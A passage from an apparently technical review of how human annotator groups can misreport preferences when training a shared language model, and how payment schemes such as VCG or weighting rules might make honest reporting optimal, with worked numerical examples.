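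The developer must also check that the reports are independent. Exact duplicates are easier to find than more careful copying. In the two-response example, two honest annotators from group 1 would agree about A and B 57% of the time, and so would two fake accounts that each chose A at random with the same 69% probability. Recruiting the annotators directly is therefore safer than searching their answers for fraud, but it does not stop real annotators from agreeing beforehand to understate how much they like a compromise, as the partners who report C at 0.41 do.

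## What happens when groups act on these incentives?

In the two-response example, honest reports give A a probability of 0.375 under Nash welfare and about 0.12 under a utilitarian sum with a KL penalty of 0.1. If the trainer accepts any rewards between 0 and 1 and each group reports whatever benefits it most, group 1 reports 1 for A and 0 for B, while group 2 reports its true rewards, 0 for A and 1 for B. Both rules then give A a probability of 0.5, and neither group can gain by changing its report. The choice between the two objectives therefore no longer affects the policy.

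Strategic reporting lowers the true Nash product by only 4% here. It can do much more damage when there are more groups and they can hide how much they value a compromise.

### The distortion game

Economists study this situation as a distortion game. Each party declares a utility function, a bargaining rule picks an outcome as if the declarations were true, and each party judges the outcome by its true utility. Each party has a dominant declaration if the parties' rankings are known. When rankings are private, theorists look for Nash equilibria.

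*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two people who divide several goods. Sobel proved that certain market outcomes are always equilibria of the distortion game, under Nash's rule and several others. In these outcomes, both people have the same amount of artificial money, the goods have prices at which everything sells, and each person buys the best bundle they can afford. Economists call the outcomes "constrained" because neither person can plan to buy more of a good than exists. People who lie can therefore still reach an allocation that is fair and efficient by their true preferences.

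Kıbrıs's 2002 paper extends this to public goods, which everyone consumes together, just as a group uses a shared model. In his economy, each party owns some of a private good, and they can turn part of it into a single public good. The equivalent of a market outcome is a Lindahl allocation, in which each party pays its own price per unit of the public good, everyone wants the same quantity at those prices, and the payments together cover the cost. Again, a constrained version prevents anyone from planning to use more than the economy contains.

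A linear declaration states a fixed rate of exchange, for instance that a unit of the public good is always worth 0.3 units of the private good to the party. Kıbrıs proves two results about such declarations:

- Every constrained Lindahl allocation is an equilibrium outcome, in which each party declares its Lindahl price as its rate of exchange.
- Every equilibrium in linear declarations gives a constrained Lindahl allocation, provided that each party prefers any bundle containing some of both goods to any bundle missing one. Kıbrıs calls this condition interiority, and without it some equilibria are inefficient.

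Both results hold for every bargaining rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than when they started. They don't cover equilibria in which parties make non-linear declarations, and these equilibria can be inefficient.

### What a shared model lacks

Lindahl prices also make sense for a policy. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) studies residents who vote on how a city should divide money between projects. It shows that with linear utilities, the division that maximises Nash welfare is a Lindahl equilibrium, even though there is no private good and the prices are imaginary.

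In the two-response example, each group has half of an imaginary budget of 1. With honest reports, group 1's prices are 1 for A and 0.2 for B, and group 2's are 0 and 0.8. The two groups' prices for each response add up to 1, and each group spends exactly 0.5 when p = 0.375. If group 1 denies that it likes B, its price for B drops to 0 and group 2 has to pay the full price of 1, so group 2's 0.5 buys B only half the time.

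The policy trained on honest reports is therefore a Lindahl outcome, but it is not an equilibrium of the distortion game, because group 1 gains by hiding that it likes B. Kıbrıs's first result does not carry over, since groups that share a model have no private good to give up and so cannot state a rate of exchange. Interiority also fails, because a group whose favourite response is A would most prefer a policy that always produced A.

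Kıbrıs's game also relies on a way of breaking ties that a trainer is unlikely to use. In the earlier case, the initial model mixes A and B equally, each group's baseline is its value for that model, and a compromise C is worth 0.7 to both. If both groups report C at exactly 0.5, the trainer sees no policy that would help both. In Kıbrıs's game, each party also names an outcome, so both could name C and get 0.7 each. A trainer with even a weak KL penalty would keep the initial model, which is worth 0.5 to each.

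### When everybody hides the compromise

Suppose ten groups of equal weight each have their own favourite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all value a compromise C at 0.6. With honest reports and baselines of zero, Nash welfare training always produces C. Some groups then report that C is worth nothing to them:

| Groups that deny liking C | Each liar's true value | Each honest group's value |
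|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.10 | – |

As long as at least two other groups remain honest, a group gets 0.04 more by lying than by telling the truth. But each new liar reduces what every other group gets by 0.06. If all ten lie, the trainer never produces C, and every group gets a sixth of what it would have got if all had been honest. No group can then do better by becoming honest alone, because it would be C's only supporter, and its tenth of the imaginary budget does more good spent on its own favourite.

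Economists measure this kind of loss by the price of anarchy, which here is the Nash welfare (as a geometric mean) of the honest outcome divided by that of the worst equilibrium. This ratio is 6 in this example and would approach 10 if C were worth nearly 1 to everyone. With n equally weighted groups and non-negative rewards, it can't exceed n, because a group can always get at least 1/n of its highest possible value by reporting only its favourite response.

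The worst equilibrium is fragile. If two of the ten groups agreed to admit that they like C, the trainer would produce it 20% of the time and each of the two would get 0.12 instead of 0.10. In this case, coordination helps the groups that take part without hurting the others.

### Why markets for private goods lose less

The loss is much smaller when each party receives its own share of the goods. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) studies the Fisher market, in which buyers spend fixed budgets of money on divisible goods and have no other use for the money. If each buyer's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the goods in it, the market equilibrium maximises Nash welfare, with each buyer weighted by its budget. The organiser computes this equilibrium from the values buyers report, so buyers can gain by lying. For example,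 the only buyer who wants a certain good can pretend to have almost no interest in it, get it cheaply, and spend the rest of its money on a good that someone else wants.

Brânzei and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy in this market is at most 2. They start from any equilibrium of the reporting game and suppose that one buyer switches to reporting its true values for the goods it would have received if everyone were honest, and zero for all other goods. Some prices may rise. The other buyers of the goods whose prices rise were already spending all their money on those goods, so any extra money comes from the buyer who switched, and the total increase is at most that buyer's budget.

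This means the buyer's honest bundle costs at most its equilibrium cost plus the buyer's budget. If that total were three times the budget, the buyer could afford a third of the bundle. Switching to that third would not benefit the buyer, so the buyer's equilibrium bundle must be worth at least a third as much as the honest one.

The final step adds up these limits for all the buyers. Together, the honest bundles contain every good exactly once, so their total cost at equilibrium prices equals all the money in the market. Adding the buyers' budgets brings the combined limit to twice that amount. The budget-weighted average ratio of honest to equilibrium value is therefore at most 2. A geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary average, so the geometric mean of these ratios, with the same weights, is also at most 2.

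This step fails for a shared policy. The ten groups' honest "bundles" are all the same response, C, so they don't divide a fixed stock of goods. A group that wants C also depends on the others' reports to keep C in the policy, whereas a buyer can pay for a private good and keep it whatever the others claim.

Even for private goods, the exact price of anarchy is unknown, but it lies between about 1.44 and 2 when buyers have additive values. If goods are useless without each other, like left and right shoes, the loss can reach a factor equal to the number of buyers, as it can with a shared policy.

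### The most that one party can gain

A related measure, the incentive ratio, is the largest factor by which one party can multiply its own value by lying while the others' reports stay fixed. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive ratio*, prove that it is 2 for Fisher markets with additive values. A buyer with a share e of all the money can multiply its value by at most 2 − e, so the limit is higher for buyers with less money.

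A numerical example illustrates their worst case. A small buyer has 10% of the money and values two goods at 0.1 and 0.9. A large buyer has the other 90% and values them at 0.01 and 0.99. With honest reports, the small buyer spends everything on the first good and gets a value of 0.1. If it reports the large buyer's values instead, the first good's price drops from 0.1 to 0.01. The small buyer can then afford all of the first good and about 9% of the second, which together are worth about 0.18 to it. As its share of the money shrinks, with the values adjusted to match, the value it gets by misreporting approaches twice what it gets by reporting honestly.

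Chen and colleagues regard a ratio of 2 as a fairly weak incentive, partly because a buyer needs complete information to achieve it. They simulated random markets with 10 to 30 buyers and tried 1,000 random lies in each. The best of these raised the buyer's value by at most 15%, and sometimes none helped. A buyer who computed the best possible lie instead of guessing might do better.

*Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to groups of buyers who lie together. In a coalition of any size, at least one member can at most double its value. But a coalition of c buyers can multiply one member's value by up to c + 1 without making any other member worse off.

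Aziz, Lederer and Vollen proved that one party's gain is also limited to a factor of 2 under a shared policy. But the collective damage can be large even when the incentive ratio is low. In the ten-group example, the first group to lie gains less than 7%, but every group loses 83% if all ten lie.

### One strategic labeller

Under a utilitarian sum, a single liar can make the outcome much worse. In an example by Kleine Buening and colleagues, response A is worth 0.5 to each of two labellers, while B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. A utilitarian trainer picks A, but if the first labeller claims that A is worthless, the trainer picks B. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the lowest value, if B is worth 0.375 to the second labeller instead of nothing. In the original example, the lie would lead a Nash welfare trainer to mix A and B equally, so the liar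 would get 0.625 instead of the 0.75 they get under the utilitarian sum.

The worst case uses a feature that nobody values. Suppose there are eleven labellers, and the trainer caps the strength of their preferences so that no response can be worth more than 1 to any of them. Ten labellers care mildly about accuracy, and the eleventh cares only about humour. Response A is accurate and is worth about 0.1 to each of the ten. Response B contains a trace of humour, worth 0.01 to the eleventh, and many bullet points, which are worth nothing to anyone.

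If every labeller reports honestly, the trainer chooses A, for a total of about 1. The eleventh labeller can't change this by exaggerating its love of humour, because B contains so little humour that the cap keeps B's reported reward low. But it can claim to love bullet points as much as the cap allows. B's reported reward then rises to almost 1, just above the total for A, and the trainer switches to B. As a result, the other ten labellers get nothing and the eleventh gets 0.01.

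The researchers state this loss in terms of average welfare, but they use the sum of the labellers' rewards in their proof. In the example, the true average falls from about 0.09 to 0.001, which is a large proportional drop but a small one compared with the maximum reward of 1. The example also depends on the others having preferences so weak that one labeller at the cap can outweigh ten.

This attack fails against the textbook form of Nash welfare. The eleventh labeller's true rewards for A and B are 0 and 0.01, and its false ones are 0 and almost 1. For these two responses, the lie only multiplies the labeller's rewards by a constant, which has no effect because Nash welfare is scale invariant. With baselines of zero, the trained model produces B one time in eleven whether or not the labeller lies, and the others keep ten elevenths of their value.

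No other lie by a single labeller could do more harm on this measure. If we divide each of n parties' reported values under any other policy by its value under the Nash optimum, the ratios add up to at most n. With one liar, the geometric mean of the other parties' values is therefore at least (n − 1)/n of the best they could have had without the liar. With unequal weights, a liar that holds 10% of the total weight can lower the others' weighted geometric mean by at most 10%. These limits require that rewards are non-negative, baselines are zero and the liar can't inflate the weights.

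The constant that Zhong and colleagues add to every reward weakens the protection. With a constant of 2, the bullet-point lie raises the probability of B from 0 to one in eleven, which is still fairly harmless. But if A were worth only 0.05 to each of the ten honest labellers, the same lie would raise the probability of B from 0 to 1. The total value would fall from 0.5 to 0.01, as it would under a utilitarian sum.

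### Knowledge and numbers

Some lies require little knowledge of the other groups. A group can exaggerate under a utilitarian sum knowing only what it wants. The eleventh labeller needed to find a feature that distinguished B from A, which it could do by reading the responses, and to guess that the others' preferences were weak.

Under Nash welfare, understating the value of the compromise C is riskier when there are fewer groups. With two groups, one that understates C too much removes it from the policy. With ten, a group can safely call C worthless if it expects at least two others to support it. But the gain from lying shrinks as the number of groups grows. In the example above, a lone liar among n groups gains 0.4/n, which is 0.04 with ten groups and 0.004 with a hundred.

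Gains do not always shrink in this way. Fain and colleagues describe a population in which two people prefer different projects and everyone else is indifferent between them. Suppose one person values the first project at 1/3 and the second at 2/3, while the other values them at 2/3 and 1/3. The Nash rule divides the money equally and gives each person a value of 1/2. If the person who prefers the second project claims to care only about that one, it gets all the money and that person's value rises to 2/3, however many indifferent people there are. The gain depends on how many groups care about the responses in dispute, and for a specialised prompt that may be only two or three.

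The liar in this example needs to know who else cares. Fain and colleagues point out that if people know only the distribution from which others' preferences are drawn, the most they can expect to gain by lying shrinks to nothing as the population grows. That is reassuring for a developer who collects data from thousands of separate individuals, but it is little reassurance when five departments of one company share a model, because each probably knows what the others want.

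Groups can also learn what they don't know about each other's preferences. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (Barzanti and Mastroleo, 2018) proves that when two parties know each other's preferences, every efficient negotiation method in a broad class that includes Nash's can be manipulated. Barzanti and Mastroleo warn that software that learns the parties' preferences during a negotiation to find better deals could be adapted to exploit them. A developer who retrains a model several times gives groups a similar opportunity, because each version's responses contain evidence about what the other groups reported.

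## How do payments make utilitarian training truthful?

Groups pay nothing for telling the lies described so far. A trainer can change this by charging each group for the effect of its report on the other groups. In the two-response example with a KL penalty of 0.1, this charge leaves group 1 worse off if it doubles its reported rewards than if it reports truthfully, even though doubling them makes the model answer A almost every time.

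### The fine-tuning game

Sun and colleagues worked out this idea for language models in a paper they first circulated in 2024 and presented at NeurIPS in 2025. In their setup, group i has w_i members with the same preferences. The trainer announces a training rule and a payment rule, then collects each group's report of its rewards and size. The trainer then trains one model and charges each group.

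The training rule picks the policy that maximises

S = w_1V_1 + … + w_nV_n − D,

where D is the KL penalty or another penalty from the same broad family. A group's final utility is the total value of the policy to its members minus the payment. Economists call this quasi-linear utility. It implies that money can compensate a group for a worse policy, always at the same rate.

Without payments, honesty is rarely a group's best choice. A group that likes all responses equally gains nothing by lying, but other groups can gain by understating how much they value their least favourite response, as described earlier, unless they already value it at zero. For groups that do, Sun and colleagues derive a test of whether slightly changing the reward they report for a single response would help them.

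With a KL penalty, the test is whether the group values the response more than the policy's average output. If it does, the group gains by overstating its reward for that response, and if it values the response less, it gains by understating it. In an earlier example, group 1 valued A, B and the compromise C at 1, 0 and 0.6, and the penalised utilitarian policy gave it a value of about 0.58. Group 1 values C slightly more than that, so it gains by overstating C. Reporting C at 1 raises the group's value from the policy to about 0.60.

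If the trainer fixes every group's highest reward at 1, this test rules out honesty as the best choice unless every response between the group's best and worst is worth exactly as much as the policy's average, which would be a coincidence. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a related result for trainers who pool everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. In that setting, a person always gains by scaling up their reported preferences further, so no misreport is optimal.

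### Charging for the loss to others

The standard remedy is the VCG payment, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026) describes the procedure and applies it to supply chain planning. Everyone reports how much they value each option, the organiser picks the option with the highest total reported value, and each participant pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others.

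The penalty D complicates this, because it affects the choice of policy but belongs to no group. Sun and colleagues solve the problem by counting D along with the other groups' values when they calculate the loss. Let S₋ᵢ be the objective without group i's term, so it contains the other groups' reported values minus D. Group i then pays

(the highest possible S₋ᵢ) − (S₋ᵢ under the chosen policy).

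Economists call this an affine maximiser payment. The proof that it makes honesty a dominant strategy is short:

1. Whatever group i reports, its utility is its true value for the chosen policy, plus S₋ᵢ under that policy, minus the highest possible S₋ᵢ.
2. The first two terms add up to the trainer's objective S, calculated with group i's true rewards and size.
3. Group i's report has no effect on the last term.
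4. Group i therefore wants the policy that maximises S with its true rewards and size, and the trainer chooses that policy if group i reports them.

The second step requires group i's value to enter the objective directly, in the same units as money. Sun and colleagues say that the method does not cover Nash welfare.

In the two-response example, with the penalty of 0.1 and an initial model that mixes A and B equally, group 1's options look like this if group 2 is honest:

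| Group 1's reported rewards for A and B | Probability of A | Group 1's true value | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.202 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 1 and 0.2 (truth) | 0.119 | 0.295 | 0.083 | 0.213 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.431 | 0.169 |
| 2 and 0.4 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.002 |

Doubling its rewards still gets group 1 nearly everything it wants from the model, but the payment takes almost all of the benefit.

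The example also shows why D belongs in the charge. If the trainer counted only group 2's value when calculating the loss, group 1 could gain about 0.02 in utility by halving its reported rewards. Group 1 would then do best when the sum of values alone is highest, which happens when the model always answers B, but the trainer keeps some probability on A to stay close to the initial model.

Sun and colleagues prove that an honest group gets at least as much utility from taking part as it would from free use of the model trained for the other groups. For group 1, taking part gives a utility of 0.213, compared with 0.200 from that model. The guarantee does not cover other alternatives, so a group with a good enough model of its own may still leave.

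### Where the guarantee stops

The proof holds the other groups' reports fixed, so it doesn't cover lies that groups coordinate. Suppose groups 1 and 2 have one member each and want A, group 3 has three members and wants B, and there is no KL penalty. If all three are honest, the model answers B. If groups 1 and 2 each claim to have four members, A wins by 8 to 3. Removing either liar would still leave A ahead by 4 to 3, so neither changes the outcome alone or pays anything. A single department could do the same by registering as two groups.

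The model also assumes that a reward of 1 is worth the same amount of money to every member of every group. Sun and colleagues normalise the rewards, so under the rule that fixes each group's maximum, every member's favourite response is worth one unit of money. In reality, some groups would pay more than others. A group whose members would pay only half a unit for their favourite response gains by reporting half its true size. The trainer then learns how much each group would pay, not how many members it has, and a rich group gets more influence than a poor one with the same size and tastes.

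The payments may also bear little relation to the cost of training. In the two-response example, group 1 pays 0.083 and group 2 pays 0.668, because the policy mostly follows group 2's wishes. Together they pay about 0.75 for a model worth 1.18 to them. Sun and colleagues present the payments as a way to share the cost of training, but the formula does not include that cost. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* acknowledges the general problem that VCG payments do not balance the budget. If training costs more than 0.75, the trainer must cover the rest from another source or charge more.

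### How much freedom the trainer has over payments

The trainer can add to a group's payment or subtract from it without affecting honesty, as long as the adjustment doesn't depend on that group's report. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common training rules, no other adjustment preserves honesty, a property economists call payment equivalence.

If group sizes are public, payment equivalence holds for every training rule that some payment can make truthful. This is because tiny steps can connect any two reward functions, and the truthfulness requirement determines how much the payment may change at each step. Private sizes are harder to handle because they are whole numbers, so no sequence of tiny steps leads from a size of 3 to a size of 4. The researchers connect the two sizes through a group that likes all responses equally, since such a group has no effect on the policy whether it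 reports 3 members or 4. The argument also requires that small changes in the reports lead to small changes in the policy, which the researchers prove for the KL penalty and one other common penalty.

A group that likes all responses equally pays nothing under the affine maximiser rule, so any discount would mean paying that group to take part. The affine maximiser payment is therefore the lowest that keeps every group honest without the trainer ever having to pay a group.

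The other limit is on surcharges. Suppose group i wants a response that the initial model almost never gives, and all the other groups want the opposite. The trained model will be nearly worthless to group i, so even a small surcharge would leave it worse off than if it had no model. A trainer who promises that no honest group will end up with negative utility must therefore charge almost exactly the affine maximiser payment in such cases, and so cannot add a fixed entry fee to cover the cost of training.

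### Errors in the rewards

In practice, the trainer has only estimates of the groups' rewards and values. Sun and colleagues show that if each reward is off by at most ε, group i can gain at most 2w_iε by misreporting its rewards. Errors of this size change each member's average by at most ε, so they can lower an honest group's payoff by up to w_iε and raise the payoff from lying by up to the same amount.

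For a group of ten whose rewards are accurate to within 0.05, the limit is 1, the value one member places on their favourite response. The researchers expect groups to be honest when finding and carrying out a good lie would cost more than this. That is plausible if the errors in the rewards are small, but they are large when the rewards are fitted to a modest number of comparisons. The true gap between A and B is 0.8, and with 100 honest comparisons from group 1, the fitted gap would typically be off by about 0.22. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error falls to about 0.02.

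### One more training run per group

To calculate group i's payment, the trainer needs the highest possible S₋ᵢ, which means finding the model it would have trained without group i. With n groups, this takes n training runs in addition to the one that produces the final model. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts.

The first method replaces the separately trained model with the checkpoint that has the highest S₋ᵢ among those developers routinely save during training. This takes almost no extra compute and never produces a negative payment, because the final model is one of the candidates. But group i's report affects the whole training run, including the checkpoints it produces, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The researchers argue that this effect is too complicated for a group to exploit in practice, but they do not test this.

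The second shortcut is to train a model without group i but stop early. Honesty remains optimal because group i still can't influence that model. But the early-stopped model may be so poor that the other groups are better off with the final model, in which case the trainer owes group i money. In the two-response example, S₋₁ is 0.93 for the best model without group 1 and 0.85 for the final model. If the early-stopped model reached only 0.80, the trainer would pay group 1 about 0.05 instead of collecting 0.08.

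### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on two tasks using Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. In the first task, the model acted as an assistant, and one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. In the second, it summarised Reddit posts, and one group cared about faithfulness and the other about overall summary quality. The two groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

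Group 1 tried two kinds of lie: multiplying its reported size by a factor α, or reporting β times its own reward plus (1 − β) times the other group's. With β = 2, for example, it reported twice its own reward minus the other group's, which made its preferences look more polarised than they were. Increasing either α or β gave group 1 a policy it valued more. Once the researchers subtracted the payments, no lie left group 1 better off than telling the truth in any of the settings.

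A simulation with three groups gives exact figures. The groups had 4, 5 and 3 members and valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. Group 1 misreported its size while the others were honest:

| Group 1's reported size | Group 1's valuation | Payment | Group 1's utility | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 (truth) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
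| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

If group 1 triples its reported size, it gets its ideal model and the other two groups get nothing. It then has to pay 6.51, the most the other two could have had in total without it. In every row, group 1's utility is social welfare minus 6.51, as the proof requires, so group 1 does best when social welfare is as high as possible.

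Polarised rewards had a similar effect in a simulation with groups of 3, 1 and 4. Setting β to 2 raised group 1's valuation from 0.79 to 2.66 but lowered its utility from 0.79 to −1.04. Smaller lies sometimes made no difference. In the first simulation, claiming 6 members instead of 4 led to the same model and payment as telling the truth, so honesty was one of several best choices.

These results are stronger evidence that lying is advantageous without payments than that payments work in practice. In the Llama-2 experiments, the researchers trained a model for each reward and blended the models' weights to create a fixed set of candidates. For each combination of reports, they picked the best candidate from this set instead of training a new model. The proof guarantees that honesty is optimal when the set is fixed, so the experiments could hardly have shown otherwise. The researchers did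 not test the shortcuts for calculating payments, or whether people who understood the rules would answer honestly.

In another simulation, with five groups and ten possible responses, group 1 overstated its favourite response and understated its least favourite by the same amount. The average results over 100,000 random cases show how weak the penalty for a small lie is:

| Size of the lie | Average gain in valuation | Average loss in utility after payment |
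|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0087 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.0056 |

A lie ten times as large as the smallest one reduces the group's utility by nearly 80 times as much. This pattern is typical near an optimum, where utility is almost flat. The payments strongly discourage large lies, but a group that exaggerates slightly, out of habit or by mistake, has little reason to correct itself.

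### Charging individual labellers

In *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply VCG payments to individuals instead of groups. They ask labellers to give each answer a probability instead of picking a winner. The trainer combines these probabilities into one pooled opinion and trains the model on that.

Labellers can have an incentive to lie when a rule pools their opinions by taking the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose one labeller gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and all the others give them 0.2 and 0.8. The pooled probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. If the first labeller reports 13/15 and 2/15 instead, the pooled probabilities become exactly 0.6 and 0.4, which match that labeller's true opinion.

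To prevent this, the trainer chooses the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance from the labellers' reports. Each labeller pays for any increase their report causes in the total distance between the pooled opinion and the other labellers' reports. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, for the same reason as in Sun and colleagues' model. The trainer can calculate each labeller's charge by pooling the reports again without theirs, which requires no extra training runs.

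This saving depends on what labellers want. Park and colleagues assume that labellers care about how close the pooled opinion is to their own and what they pay, but not directly about the trained model. Group 1 in the two-response example doesn't fit this assumption, because it wants the model to answer A as often as possible.

Labellers would also have to pay to give their opinions, when normally they are paid for them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or that an AI company could impose it through negative payments. A company that already pays its labellers might deduct the charge from their fees.

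### Paying people for honest comparisons

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) reverses the direction of payment, with a planner compensating several people for the burden it divides among them. The paper's example is an electricity grid that needs households to change when they use heating and cooling. Households find it hard to put a price on their discomfort, so the planner asks them to compare pairs of options and estimates their costs with the Bradley-Terry model. It then chooses the cheapest plan and pays each household according to the VCG formula. The households care about both the plan and the money.

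The planner chooses its questions before it sees any answers, so households can't steer the questions with false replies. With K questions per household, the limit on what a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. This limit holds with high probability however the household chooses its false answers. Sun and colleagues' limit of 2w_iε, by contrast, takes the size of the errors as given.

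The researchers simulated 1,000 questions per household and compared VCG with a simpler scheme that paid households whatever costs their answers implied. Each household's true cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5. Under the simpler scheme, a household that answered as if its parameters were 0.2 higher gained up to 0.22. Under VCG, no household gained more than 0.03 from any of the four lies the researchers tested. They did not search for the best possible lie, so these figures don't show how close a household could get to the theoretical limit.

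To apply this method to language models, a trainer would need a way to convert comparisons into money. Landolt and colleagues assume that the planner already knows how consistently people answer when two options differ in utility by a given amount, and that some option costs each household nothing. Comparisons alone don't determine the scale or the zero point of a group's rewards, so the trainer would need similar assumptions to calculate payments from them.

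### Rewarding accuracy with influence

A trainer can sometimes do without payments if it can check the answers later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies a navigation service that asks its users which of two model-written traffic reports is correct. Each user states a probability, and the service averages the answers, weighted by the users' records. Road sensors later show which report was correct, and the service reduces each user's weight in proportion to their squared error. An earlier version, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), compared such a scheme with plain averages and medians.

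Squared error rewards honesty about beliefs. A user who thinks a report has a 60% chance of being right expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say 60%, 0.28 if they say 80% and 0.40 if they say 100%. Other scoring rules can reward exaggeration. If the service gives a weight of 1 to answers within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 to other answers within 0.5, and 0 to the rest, the same user expects a weight of 0.3 from an honest answer and 0.6 from saying 80%.

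Hao and Duan prove that two established weighting methods also encourage lying. One estimates the truth from users' answers, so users gain weight by agreeing with the majority. The other, called Hedge, shrinks weights exponentially as errors grow, which encourages users to overstate their confidence. Taking the median answer keeps users honest, but the service never learns which users to trust. With Hao and Duan's rule, the service's average error approaches that of the best single user over time.

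Users in this setup care only about their total weight, which may bring them influence or pay, and not about the trained model's output. A group that did care about the output might accept a lower weight in exchange for a policy it prefers, and in the last round it would have no future weight to protect. The method also needs a fact to check answers against, such as a sensor reading that confirms whether a road was congested, and no such check exists for whether group 1 really likes B.

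Some older payment schemes do not need such a fact. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction, in which an organiser pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. These payments can elicit honest opinions from annotators who are motivated by money. But a department that wants a particular model could forgo the bonus, or reimburse its annotators for losing it, if the change in the policy was worth more to the department than the bonus.

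## Can payments or restricted access make Nash welfare training truthful?

VCG payments don't carry over directly to Nash welfare because, as Sun and colleagues note, they need an objective that is a sum of separate terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but each term is then the logarithm of a group's value, while the group still cares about the value itself.

In the two-response example, suppose the trainer charges group 1 for the loss it causes group 2, measured in logarithms. If group 1 is honest, p is 0.375 and group 2's value falls from 1 to 0.625. Group 1 then pays −ln 0.625, or 0.47, for a policy worth 0.5 to it, and keeps only 0.03. If it claims that B is worth 0.5 to it, the trainer always answers B, and group 1 pays nothing and keeps 0.2. If the trainer charges for the plain fall in group 2's value, an honest group 1 pays 0.375 and keeps 0.125, which is still less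 than 0.2. Both charges are so high that group 1 gains by pretending to like B more than it does. A lower charge might do better, so it helps to know what form any successful payment rule must take.

### Cycle monotonicity

Jean-Charles Rochet found the general condition in 1987, as *On the Interplay between Incentive Compatibility and Envy Freeness* (2010) recounts. Hold the other groups' reports fixed, and call a group's true rewards and size its type. For any two types t and t', let L(t, t') be what a group of type t' gains, before payments, by telling the truth instead of claiming to be t. This number is negative if the lie pays. A group of type t' will be honest only if

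charge for t' − charge for t ≤ L(t, t').

In any loop of types that ends where it started, the differences in charges cancel out, so the L terms along the loop must add up to zero or more. This requirement is called cycle monotonicity.

The condition is also sufficient, which Sun and colleagues prove in an appendix by constructing the charges. The types can be pictured as towns, with L(t, t') as the length of the road from t to t', which may be negative. The charge for each report is the length of the shortest route to it from a fixed starting town. Cycle monotonicity rules out loops that would shorten the route each time round, so a shortest route exists. The shortest route to t' can't be longer than the shortest route to t plus the road from t to t', which is the limit on charges above.

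Checking every loop is hard, and Sun and colleagues leave the search for a simpler test to future work. Checking only loops of two types is much easier, and a rule that passes satisfies a condition called weak monotonicity. The charge for t' must be high enough to stop t from claiming to be t', but not so high that t' claims to be t. *Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) reports that weak monotonicity is enough to guarantee that truthful payments exist when the set of possible types is convex and the rule chooses from a finite list of outcomes. A trainer chooses from a continuous range of policies, so passing the two-type test does not fully prove that payments can make the rule truthful, but failing it proves that they can't. With only two responses, A and B, the test requires that a group whose reward for A minus its reward for B is larger get A at least as often.

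### Unlimited stakes

Nash welfare fails the two-type test if groups can have rewards on any scale. Multiplying all of a group's rewards by the same number doesn't change the policy, so it can't change the charge either, because no group would submit a report that led to the same policy at a higher price. In the two-response example, the trainer can therefore set only one price for p = 0.375 and one for p = 0.5.

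Group 1 gains 0.1 by reporting B at 0, so to deter this lie, p = 0.5 must be priced at least 0.1 higher than p = 0.375. A group with true rewards of 100 and 20 also gets p = 0.375 if it is honest, but it gains 10 from the same lie. However large the price difference is, some group has enough at stake to gain by lying and paying it. The same is true of any profitable lie, so with unlimited stakes, payments can make a scale-invariant rule truthful only if the rule was already strategyproof without them.

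The stakes don't have to differ by much for pricing to fail. A group with true rewards of 1 and 0 should get p = 0.5, which is worth 0.5 to it, while p = 0.375 is worth 0.375. If the price difference between the two is more than 0.125, this group will pretend to like B. A group with rewards of 2 and 0.4 lies unless the difference is at least 0.2, so no price difference keeps both groups truthful.

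Dobzinski, Oren and Vondrák (2024), in *Fairness and Incentive Compatibility via Percentage Fees*, show that ordinary payments can't get close to the highest Nash welfare in auctions. To illustrate their argument, suppose Alice values item a at 1 and item b at 100, while Bob values a at 100 and b at 1,000,000. Giving a to Alice and b to Bob makes the product of their values 1,000,000, while the reverse makes it 10,000, so any reasonable approximation has to choose the first division.

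Bob's values then change to 1,000,000,000 for a and 1,001,000,000 for b. The best division now gives a to Bob and b to Alice, with a product of 100 billion. But b is worth 1,000,000 more to Bob than a, up from 999,900, so by weak monotonicity he must still get b. He can't have both items, because Alice would have nothing and the product would be zero. The rule must therefore keep the first division, whose product is about 1% of the best one, and larger numbers can make that percentage arbitrarily small. The example also covers a trainer who has to give one fixed response, because each division could instead be a response that Alice and Bob both read.

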